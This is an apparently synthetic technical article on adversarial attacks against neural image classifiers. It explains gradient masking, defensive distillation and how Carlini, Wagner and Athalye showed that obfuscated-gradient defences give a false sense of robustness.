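# Gradient masking and confidence-based attacks on neural classifiers

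## How attacks use a classifier's gradients and confidence scores

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help find them. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed within a stated limit so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, assigned the result to a different class.

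Researchers measure how well a classifier withstands such changes by attacking it. An image with thousands of pixels has too many permitted changes to try them all, so attackers need a signal that shows which small changes bring the classifier closer to a wrong answer. Most use the model's gradients or the confidence scores it returns with each prediction. Certain training objectives and output formats degrade these signals without removing the adversarial examples, so the attacks fail and the classifier looks robust when it is not.

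### From logits to confidence

For each input x, a neural classifier computes one raw score per class, z_1 to z_K. These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

A classifier's confidence in a class is the probability p_i it assigns to that class. The temperature T, normally 1, controls how evenly the probability is spread across classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a temperature near 0 puts nearly all the probability on the top class, while a very high one spreads it evenly. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the prediction stays the same.

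The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes and a temperature of 1, the top class gets a confidence of 73% if its logit leads by 1, and 99.995% if it leads by 10. At a temperature of 0.1, a lead of 1 also gives 99.995%, because the softmax divides the logits by the temperature.

For an input with true class y, the logit margin is z_y minus the largest other logit, and an attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero. The input's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, depends on the margin relative to how fast the margin can fall as the input moves. If the logits are very steep, an input can be close to the boundary even when its margin is huge.

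### The gradient of the cross-entropy

The gradient of a function at an input lists, for each pixel, how fast the function rises as that pixel's value rises. In training, gradients with respect to the model's weights guide the updates. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. The function is usually the cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, and the attacker tries to raise it:

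```
CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)
```

Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives Σ_j p_j ∇z_j, an average of all the logit gradients with the probabilities as weights. Subtracting ∇z_y and separating the true class from the others gives the expression in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*:

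```
∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇z_j
```

Since the probabilities sum to one, 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes. Spreading the first term over those classes leaves a simpler form:

```
∇CE = Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇(z_j − z_y)
```

The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the vectors ∇(z_j − z_y), one for each wrong class j. Each vector points in the direction that raises class j's logit fastest relative to the logit of the true class y, and its weight is the probability the classifier assigns to j. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, which is 0.1 when the classifier is 90% confident in the true class and one millionth when it is 99.9999% confident. In the second case, the gradient is at most one millionth as long as the longest of these vectors.

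Multiplying all the logits by a factor c also makes those vectors c times longer, but this makes up for the loss only while confidence is modest. On an input that the model classifies correctly, the wrong classes' probabilities fall roughly exponentially in c, which soon outweighs the linear increase in the vectors' length.

### One gradient step, many steps, and the margin loss

An attacker also needs a rule for what counts as a small change. Carlini and Wagner list three common measures: the number of pixels that differ (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). An L∞ limit of ε allows an attacker to change every pixel by up to ε.

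The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step under that limit:

```
x′ = x + ε · sign(∇CE(x, y))
```

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves each pixel by ε in that direction. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change of at most ε per pixel would increase it more.

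Goodfellow and colleagues thought that neural networks are close enough to linear for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to work, and that this linearity is the main reason adversarial examples exist. If a linear function has n weights with average absolute value m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. For two-class logistic regression, a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change of that size. One such model told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) raised the error to 99%.

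Deep networks are only roughly linear, and a single long step can overshoot or head in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the L∞ version and credits it to Madry and colleagues:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the limit around it.
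2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region. For L∞ this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of iterations.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss when used as an attack. Croce and Hein found that its success depends heavily on the step size, and that the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so a large iteration count is poor evidence of a strong attack.

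Nothing obliges an attacker to climb the cross-entropy. The margin loss takes the logit margin with its sign reversed:

```
CW(x, y) = max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y
```

The margin loss, z_j − z_y, is the logit of the strongest wrong class j minus the logit of the correct class y. It is positive exactly when the classifier gets the input wrong. Its gradient, ∇(z_j − z_y), also appears in the cross-entropy gradient, but there it is multiplied by p_j, the probability the classifier assigns to class j. In the margin loss its weight is 1, so high confidence does not shrink it.

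Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for pushing an image into a chosen wrong class, using an ordinary, undefended network for handwritten digits. Two of the objectives measured the gap between the strongest other class and the chosen one, one using probabilities and the other using logits. With a randomly chosen target class, the probability version succeeded on 44%, 63% or 74% of attempts, depending on how the search kept pixel values in range. The logit version succeeded on 100% with all three methods. Carlini and Wagner attributed the poor performance of another probability-based objective to its gradient around the starting image, which was so small that the attack had to multiply the objective by about a million on average to start changing the image. A softmax can therefore weaken an attack even on a standard model. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling of the logits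 could in principle mask the gradient of the logit-based margin loss too.

### What the attacker can see

These attacks assume access to the model's internals. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model completely, from black-box attackers, who can only send it inputs, possibly a limited number, and read its outputs. The kind of output the model returns makes a large difference to a black-box attacker.

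| Attack | What the attacker has | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The full model, including gradients | The gradient of a loss |
| Score-based | Returned probabilities or logits | How the scores change between queries |
| Label-only (decision-based) | The predicted class | Where the label flips |
| Transfer | Another model, with full access to it | The other model's gradients |

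A score-based attacker can rebuild an approximate gradient from the scores. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe the usual recipe. Let f(x) be the gap between the two largest returned probabilities, which the attacker wants to close. The attacker draws m random directions u_1 to u_m from a standard normal distribution, queries the model a small distance μ along each, and computes

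```
ĝ = (1/m) Σ_i [ (f(x + μ u_i) − f(x)) / μ ] · u_i
```

This is a finite-difference estimate. Each bracket approximates the slope of f along one random direction, and multiplying by u_i turns that slope into a vector. Directions that reduce the gap get a negative sign, and over many draws the average approaches the true gradient. The attacker then takes a projected step against ĝ, as in PGD. Each estimate takes m + 1 queries and is noisy when m is small.

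Random search uses no gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the model once, and keeps the change if f decreased. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another. Only the sign of f(x + μu) − f(x) matters. Square Attack, one of the most efficient random search methods, proposes changes to square patches of pixels.

Both methods require the returned numbers to change detectably. If a service returns its probabilities with enough digits, an attacker can recover the logit margin by taking logarithms, because log p_i − log p_j equals z_i − z_j at temperature 1. If the service rounds to a few decimals, this fails whenever the smaller probability rounds to zero.

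A label-only attacker cannot measure how confidence changes with the input, so it has to find the decision boundary by watching for changes in the predicted class. Javeri and colleagues say such attacks are often less query-efficient than score-based ones. But labels are enough to train a substitute for the target model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) asked the target to label a small set of inputs and trained a substitute network on the answers. They then moved each input slightly along the sign of the substitute's gradient, asked the target to label the new points, and trained again. After a few rounds, they ran FGSM on the substitute and sent the results to the target. A network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service, misclassified 84.24% of them. Against Amazon's service, they reached 96.19% with 800 queries,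 using only the top label and discarding the probabilities that Amazon returned.

### Masked gradients and real robustness

In the same work, Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by the most similar training example and has no gradient to follow. They objected that the model is still sensitive in certain directions, which an attacker can learn elsewhere, for instance from a substitute model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) later introduced "obfuscated gradients" as a special case of gradient masking, in which following the gradient fails to optimise the loss.

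Papernot and colleagues supported the objection by testing adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. They trained one model on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.3. FGSM on the model's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, whereas examples from the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack evidently missed some adversarial examples. When they trained with ε = 0.3, both rates were close to 1%, and they concluded that training against larger changes stops the black-box attack. This conclusion is much weaker than the one about the direct attack, because it rests only on single-step attacks. Both attacks could have failed because the adversarial examples were gone or because neither attack was good enough to find them.

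Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, distinguishes genuine robustness from gradient masking geometrically. A robust model's decision boundary is farther from the data. Masking leaves a short path across the boundary, but the gradient at the data point no longer reliably indicates its direction.

Two of the models that Gomes trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, show the difference. One was trained on PGD examples with ε = 8/255, the other on FGSM examples with ε = 16/255. Under an FGSM attack at ε = 8/255, the PGD-trained model classified 35% of images correctly and the FGSM-trained model 77%, higher than its 71% accuracy on unaltered images. Under PGD, the PGD-trained model's accuracy fell to 29.5% and the FGSM-trained model's fell to zero. SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries, reduced the FGSM-trained model's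 accuracy to 1%. All these figures are whole or half percentage points, which suggests a test set of only a couple of hundred images, but the drop from 77% to zero is too large to be explained by sample size.

The gradients of the FGSM-trained model were not small. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for models of this kind and found that it rose sharply close to the image and then fell, so an attacker's single long step overshot the peak. Masking therefore takes at least two forms: gradients can be too small to use, which is the form high softmax confidence produces, or they can be large but point the wrong way.

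### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. A successful attack produces an adversarial example, which proves that the model is vulnerable on that input. An attack can fail either because no permitted change flips the class or because the search missed one that does, and the failure alone is not enough to determine which. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true share of inputs that no permitted change can flip, which may be far lower.

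Carlini and Wagner write that an evaluator can either prove a lower bound on robustness, which is sound but hard, or build attacks that demonstrate an upper bound, which may be useless if the attacks are weak. Running several attacks and counting an input as robust only if all of them fail can tighten the upper bound and never loosens it.

Published papers have often overestimated robust accuracy. Croce and Hein combined three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack to make AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Croce and Hein list gradient masking, badly tuned attack settings and reliance on too few kinds of attack among the causes of such overestimates.

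### A linear classifier with its logits multiplied by 100

A classifier's gradient signal can disappear while everything else about it stays the same. For example, suppose a classifier has two classes and 100 input features. Its logit margin for the true class is w·x + b, where every entry of w is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the margin at a given input is 0.2. The probability of the wrong class is 1 / (1 + exp(margin)), and the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the input is that probability times −w. An FGSM step of size ε lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 10ε here, so ε = 0.02 reaches the decision boundary and any larger step crosses it.

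Now multiply both logits by 100, which is the same as setting the temperature to 0.01.

| | Original | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.2 | 20 |
| Probability of the wrong class | about 0.45 | about 2 in a billion |
| Size of each gradient component | 0.045 | 0.00000002 |
| Change per input needed to reach the boundary | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Margin after FGSM with ε = 0.03 | −0.1 | −10 |

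Multiplying w·x + b by 100 leaves the boundary unchanged, since w·x + b = 0 and 100(w·x + b) = 0 describe the same set of points. The original and scaled classifiers therefore have the same adversarial examples, but the scaled classifier's cross-entropy gradient is about two million times smaller. An attacker who adds the raw gradient to the input with a step size of 1 crosses the original classifier's boundary in one step, but on the scaled classifier that step covers only about a millionth of the distance to the boundary.

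A score-based attacker does no better if the service rounds probabilities to six decimals. Suppose a probe moves the input a twentieth of the way to the boundary. On the original model, the wrong class's probability rises from 0.4502 to 0.4526, which is still visible after rounding. On the scaled model, it rises from 2 in a billion to about 6 in a billion, and the service returns 0.000000 both times. The finite-difference estimate is then exactly zero, and a random search rejects the step because the score has not improved. The scaling does not hinder a label-only attacker, who gets identical answers from the two models on every query, or an attacker who builds the adversarial example on the original model and transfers it.

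FGSM and sign-based PGD also still work as long as the computer can represent the gradient, because they use only its sign, and −0.00000002 has the same sign as −0.045. With ε = 0.03, FGSM produces the same point for both classifiers, and the scaled one then gives the wrong class a confidence of 99.995%. But the computer stores numbers with limited precision, and Croce and Hein point out that when p_y is close enough to 1, the computed gradient becomes exactly zero. Its sign is then also zero, so a sign-based attack does not move.

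## Defensive distillation and the saturated softmax

Defensive distillation is a training method that leaves a deep network with oversized logits, much like those of the scaled linear classifier. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it to make networks less sensitive to small changes in the input. In the paper's tests, it cut the success rate of one attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. An OpenAI post listed it and adversarial training as the only two methods that had so far provided a significant defence. In July 2016, two researchers at Berkeley published a modified version of the same attack that succeeded on distilled networks.

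### Four steps and a change of temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress models. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on the probabilities that a large one had assigned to the training data. Papernot and colleagues kept the procedure but gave both networks the same architecture, since they wanted resistance to attack and not a smaller model. Their version has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
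2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for the class 7 and 0.4 for the class 1.
3. Train a second network, the student, on the same images with the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Deploy the student with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to stop the student from fitting the training images too tightly. They also showed that, for fixed logits, every derivative of the probabilities with respect to the input shrinks as T grows. Step 4 removes the division by T, but they thought the lower sensitivity would persist in the weights. They said this needed further formal analysis.

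The weak point is the assumption of fixed logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explain that a network trained at temperature T simply learns larger ones. The cross-entropy pushes the probabilities towards the labels, and the network can only get them there if z/T is about as large as an ordinary network's logits. So z itself grows by a factor of about T, and it stays that large when the division stops:

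```
training:     p = softmax(z / T)    z / T has ordinary size
deployment:   p = softmax(z)        z is about T times larger
```

Suppose a two-class student trained at T = 100 has a logit margin of 3 after division by T, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 5%. On deployment the logits are no longer divided by 100, so the margin is 300 and the probability of the wrong class is about 10^−130. That is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computed gradient is exactly zero.

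Carlini and Wagner checked this growth on networks for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in the undistilled network and 482 in the one distilled at T = 100, 83 times as much. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found logits about 15 times larger at T = 30 in a network that distinguished two digits, so T only roughly predicts how much the logits grow.

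### The original tests

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had developed earlier and which changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step, JSMA ranks the pixels by how much changing them would push the network towards a chosen target class, then sets the top-ranked ones to an extreme value. It repeats this until the network predicts the target or more than 112 input values have changed. For each network, they took 100 test images and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes, 900 attempts in all.

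| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

(For CIFAR-10 at T = 20, the paper's text gives 16.76% instead.) Accuracy on unaltered images stayed within 1.37 percentage points of the undistilled networks. The soft labels seem to have contributed little, because in the row for T = 1, a student trained on them was about as easy to attack as an ordinary network. Katzir and Elovici later reached a similar conclusion when they found that a single network trained at a high temperature, with no teacher, resisted attacks as well as a distilled one.

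Papernot and colleagues attributed the defence's success to the loss of gradient. Distillation at T = 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10^−40 from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. They took this as evidence of a smoother model, whose output changes little around each image. But oversized logits also flatten the probabilities around each image, without moving the decision boundary.

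They also estimated how much of an image an attacker has to change to reach the easiest wrong class. On MNIST, this rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 14.08%. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 14.08% is about 110, just under the 112 at which the attack stops. Most of these values therefore probably reflect the attack's limit rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried some attacks, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They were more confident about attackers who adapt, and did not expect an arms race because they saw no clear way for someone who knew about the distillation to exploit it.

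### Two faults in the saliency attack

Carlini and Wagner asked why JSMA fails on distilled networks and found a different fault in each of its two versions. As first published, the attack works on logits. For a target class t and a pair of pixels, it computes

```
α = Σ_{i in pair} ∂z_t/∂x_i              effect on the target's logit
β = Σ_{i in pair} Σ_{j≠t} ∂z_j/∂x_i      combined effect on all other logits
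```

and picks the pair with the largest value of −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. This treats all the other logits as equally important. If a change would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack may reject it, although the least likely class would still have a probability of practically zero. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this fault by enlarging the logits. That can't be the whole explanation, since multiplying every logit by T multiplies −αβ by T² for every pair and leaves their order as it was. The logits of a distilled network must also differ in their proportions.

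The other version uses the gradients of the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had used this version against their distilled networks, so the published 0.45% comes from it. Using probabilities weights the classes automatically, because a class with almost no probability has little effect. On a distilled network, however, the gradients of the probabilities vanish.

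The repair is to take the gradients of the probabilities and divide the logits by the distillation temperature first:

```
p̂ = softmax(z / T)
```

An attacker with full access can do this, and the order of the classes stays the same, so an image that fools the network with p̂ also fools it as deployed. Carlini and Wagner also replaced −αβ with α − β and changed one pixel at a time. Since the ten probabilities always sum to one, β is now −α, so the attack chooses the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

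With these changes, the attack reached the target class on 96.4% of attempts against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, altering 36.4 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. The comparison still rules out the large advantage for distillation reported in the original tests.

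### An objective built on logits

The repaired saliency attack was specific to one defence. In their later paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner built a more general attack that looks for the smallest change δ that turns an image x into a target class t. For the Euclidean distance, it minimises

```
‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , −κ )
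```

The first term keeps the change small. With κ = 0, the second term is positive until t has the largest logit, and then stays at zero. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest c that produces an adversarial example.

The objective f is based on the logit gap, which succeeded every time in a comparison of seven objectives. Five of the seven used probabilities, and the two of these that took the logarithm of the target's probability also succeeded every time. Taking the logarithm undoes much of the softmax's flattening. One of the two, cross-entropy, was the most common choice in earlier work, but it needed changes about a quarter larger than the logit gap did (an L2 distance of 4.35 against 3.47 for a random target). An objective that only required the target's probability to pass 0.5 succeeded on 55% to 71% of attempts, depending on how the search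 kept pixel values in range.

Carlini and Wagner attributed the difference to how the gradients change between an image and its adversarial example. Along the straight line between the two, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The average gradient they measured was about 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search soon becomes far too large, and the size of the change then has little effect on the search. The slope of the logit gap stays similar along the line, so a single c works throughout.

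The same property protects the objective from distillation. If every logit is T times larger, f is T times larger too, and dividing c by T gives back exactly the original problem (for κ = 0). The search for c makes this correction without knowing that the network is distilled. Real distilled networks aren't exact scaled copies of ordinary ones, so the attack still needed testing. Carlini and Wagner ran it at T = 100 in three versions, one for each distance measure:

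| Average change needed for a random target class | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

All three versions of the attack succeeded on every attempt against both the distilled and undistilled networks. Carlini and Wagner counted any adversarial example as a success, however large the change, so the distances are more informative than the success rates. On MNIST, the distances were 13% to 25% larger for the distilled network. On CIFAR-10, the L2 and L∞ distances were about 80% larger, a bigger increase than the phrase "almost no value" in their summary suggests. Even so, the L∞ distance was only 0.023, or about six of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. For the easiest target class on MNIST, the attack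 changed 10 pixels on the distilled network and 8.5 on the undistilled one, compared with about 110 in the original tests.

They also varied the distillation temperature T from 1 to 100 on MNIST. JSMA's success rate dropped quickly as T rose, which matched what Papernot and colleagues had reported. For the new attack, the average L2 distance to the adversarial examples was almost uncorrelated with T (−0.05).

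### High-confidence examples that transfer

The parameter κ makes it possible to attack a distilled network without using its gradients or logits. With κ = 0, the search stops increasing the target class's logit once it is the largest, so the result lies just across the decision boundary. With κ = 20, the search continues until that logit exceeds every other by at least 20. The resulting high-confidence adversarial example is more likely to remain adversarial on another model, whose boundary lies elsewhere.

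To test this, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tried the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When they distilled the second network, transfer also reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. The distilled network was therefore somewhat harder to fool with transferred examples, which needed larger changes to the input. They recommended the test for any new defence, since it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

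Attackers with less access to the model also succeeded. In the work that introduced the term "gradient masking", Papernot and colleagues, four of whom had also proposed distillation, evaded it with adversarial examples made on a substitute model. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded from such results that a transfer attack can evade any defence that obstructs the search for adversarial examples but does not correct the model's wrong predictions on them. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested distillation with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, and also found no significant gain in robustness.

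### The replies from distillation's authors

Papernot and McDaniel published new results for the defence in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* on 19 July 2016, the same month as Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They don't mention that attack or concede any weakness in the defence. In their MNIST tests, the success rate of FGSM with ε = 0.3 fell from 88.03% on the undistilled network to under 1.5% on the network distilled at T = 100.

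FGSM's success rate of under 1.5% is weak evidence of robustness. When the computed gradient is zero, FGSM returns the image unchanged, and a distilled MNIST network misclassifies about 1% of unchanged images anyway, so an attack that does nothing would have a similar success rate. Carlini and Wagner tried dividing the logits by T before running FGSM, which should have restored the gradient. The distilled network still resisted the attack, and they could not explain why.

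Katzir and Elovici found that simple gradient-sign attacks do get past distillation if they aim at a particular wrong class, an observation they credit to Ross and Doshi-Velez. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class y, and the weights in its gradient add up to 1 − p_y, which distillation drives to zero. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of a chosen class t, whose gradient is

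```
∇CE(x, t) = Σ_{j≠t} p_j ∇(z_j − z_t)
```

Here the true class is among the classes j, with a weight p_y close to 1. The gradient therefore keeps its full size, as long as the software does not round p_t to zero before taking its logarithm. Katzir and Elovici tested this on two-class MNIST at T = 30. Carlini and Wagner's FGSM attack was also targeted, and they used ten classes at T = 100, so the later result does not solve their puzzle.

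Katzir and Elovici claim that distillation protects completely against untargeted attacks, but their proof covers only attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss through the softmax. An attacker who wants any misclassification can run a targeted attack on each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input, or follow the gradient of the logit margin.

In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that no completely effective defence against adversarial examples existed yet. Three months later, Papernot and McDaniel conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could now evade the original method, both by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended model and by using optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They attributed the success of the optimisation attacks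 to gradient masking, because distillation had destroyed the gradients that FGSM and JSMA need without reducing the model's errors.

"Extending Defensive Distillation" keeps distillation but drops the high temperature, training both networks at T = 1. The teacher processes each training image about 20 times while dropout switches off neurons at random, and the spread of its logits measures its uncertainty. The student has an extra "outlier" class, and the more uncertain the teacher was about an image, the more of that image's label goes to this class. An attack fails if the student either recovers the right digit or classifies the image as an outlier.

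On MNIST, the new student classified 97.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It handled most FGSM-style and JSMA examples with an L2 change below 4, but an optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded for κ between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel also transferred adversarial examples to it from defended and undefended models, and these attacks worked about as well as direct ones. They took this as a sign that the new version masks gradients less. The inference is reasonable, since masking tends to make transfer attacks stronger than direct ones, but similar success rates can also mean that both attacks missed the same adversarial examples. The evaluation covered only MNIST, and they described it as preliminary.

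## The ICLR 2018 defences and the warning signs of masked gradients

After Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, researchers began to routinely test new defences with iterative attacks, and many later defences seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which argued for robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven of the nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues fully circumvented six of these and partly circumvented the seventh, while keeping to each paper's limits on the attacker.

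They reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from how a defence is built. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as Gomes's FGSM-trained model did. In the ICLR methods, the designers added a component, such as a preprocessing step or a source of randomness, that left attackers without a usable gradient, though some designers had not intended this.

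The table gives the accuracy that remained under the new attacks, with each method used on its own. ImageNet is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | Test data | Gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
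| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | Not obfuscated | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Not obfuscated | 15% |

The size of the permitted changes differs between rows. Five of the six CIFAR-10 results use an L∞ limit of 0.031, or about eight brightness steps, and the sixth, for cascade adversarial training, uses 0.015. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic for detecting adversarial examples, and its proponents did not offer it as a defence.

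The two methods with intact gradients both train the network on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not refute either paper's claims, but the claimed accuracy under attack for cascade adversarial training was only 16%, compared with over 70% for training on PGD examples at the same perturbation limit.

### Shattered gradients: thermometer encoding

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains an operation with no derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding is one such defence. It was an attempt to break the near-linearity of neural networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

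The code stays the same while the pixel moves from 0.61 to 0.69, then jumps just above 0.7. Its derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so an attacker who computes gradients in the usual way gets no useful gradient for the pixels.

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker runs the image through the real network, encoding included, and then computes the gradient backwards with a similar but smoother function in place of the encoding:

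```
real encoding (forward):    τ_k(x) = 1 if x > k/l, otherwise 0
stand-in (backward only):   τ̂_k(x) = min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 )
```

Here l is the number of levels. The stand-in has a slope of 1 wherever x is above the threshold k/l. For a pixel at 0.66, the attacker therefore adds up the network's gradients for the first six entries and leaves out the other four. This gradient is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective, presumably because the attacker is then optimising against a different network.

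The thermometer encoding paper introduced its own iterative attack for the discrete codes, which reduced accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 1% at about half that limit and to 0% at the full limit. The paper also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding, so the masking had made the defence worse. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained on examples from the weaker attack and therefore never learned to resist a stronger one.

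Many preprocessing defences, such as JPEG compression, change the image only slightly, so the stand-in can be the identity function. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and applies it to the original.

### Stochastic gradients: random resizing and padding

A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time, even for the same image. One of the ICLR defences resizes each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. A gradient computed for one of the 12,528 possible combinations of size and position may be of little use against another.

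In the paper's own test, an attack on a small, fixed set of these patterns reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the network had originally classified correctly. The paper dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had developed earlier, doesn't need to cover every pattern. It maximises the attacker's objective on average over the random transformations t, and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

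```
∇ E_t[ f(t(x)) ]  =  E_t[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]  ≈  (1/k) Σ_i ∇ f(t_i(x))
```

At each step, the attacker draws k fresh transformations, averages their gradients and moves the image accordingly. Because the transformations change at each step, the attack can't overfit to a few patterns. Athalye and colleagues say such overfitting weakened the original attack. EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% at ε = 0.031. It also reached the chosen target class every time, even though the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image on all ten random draws.

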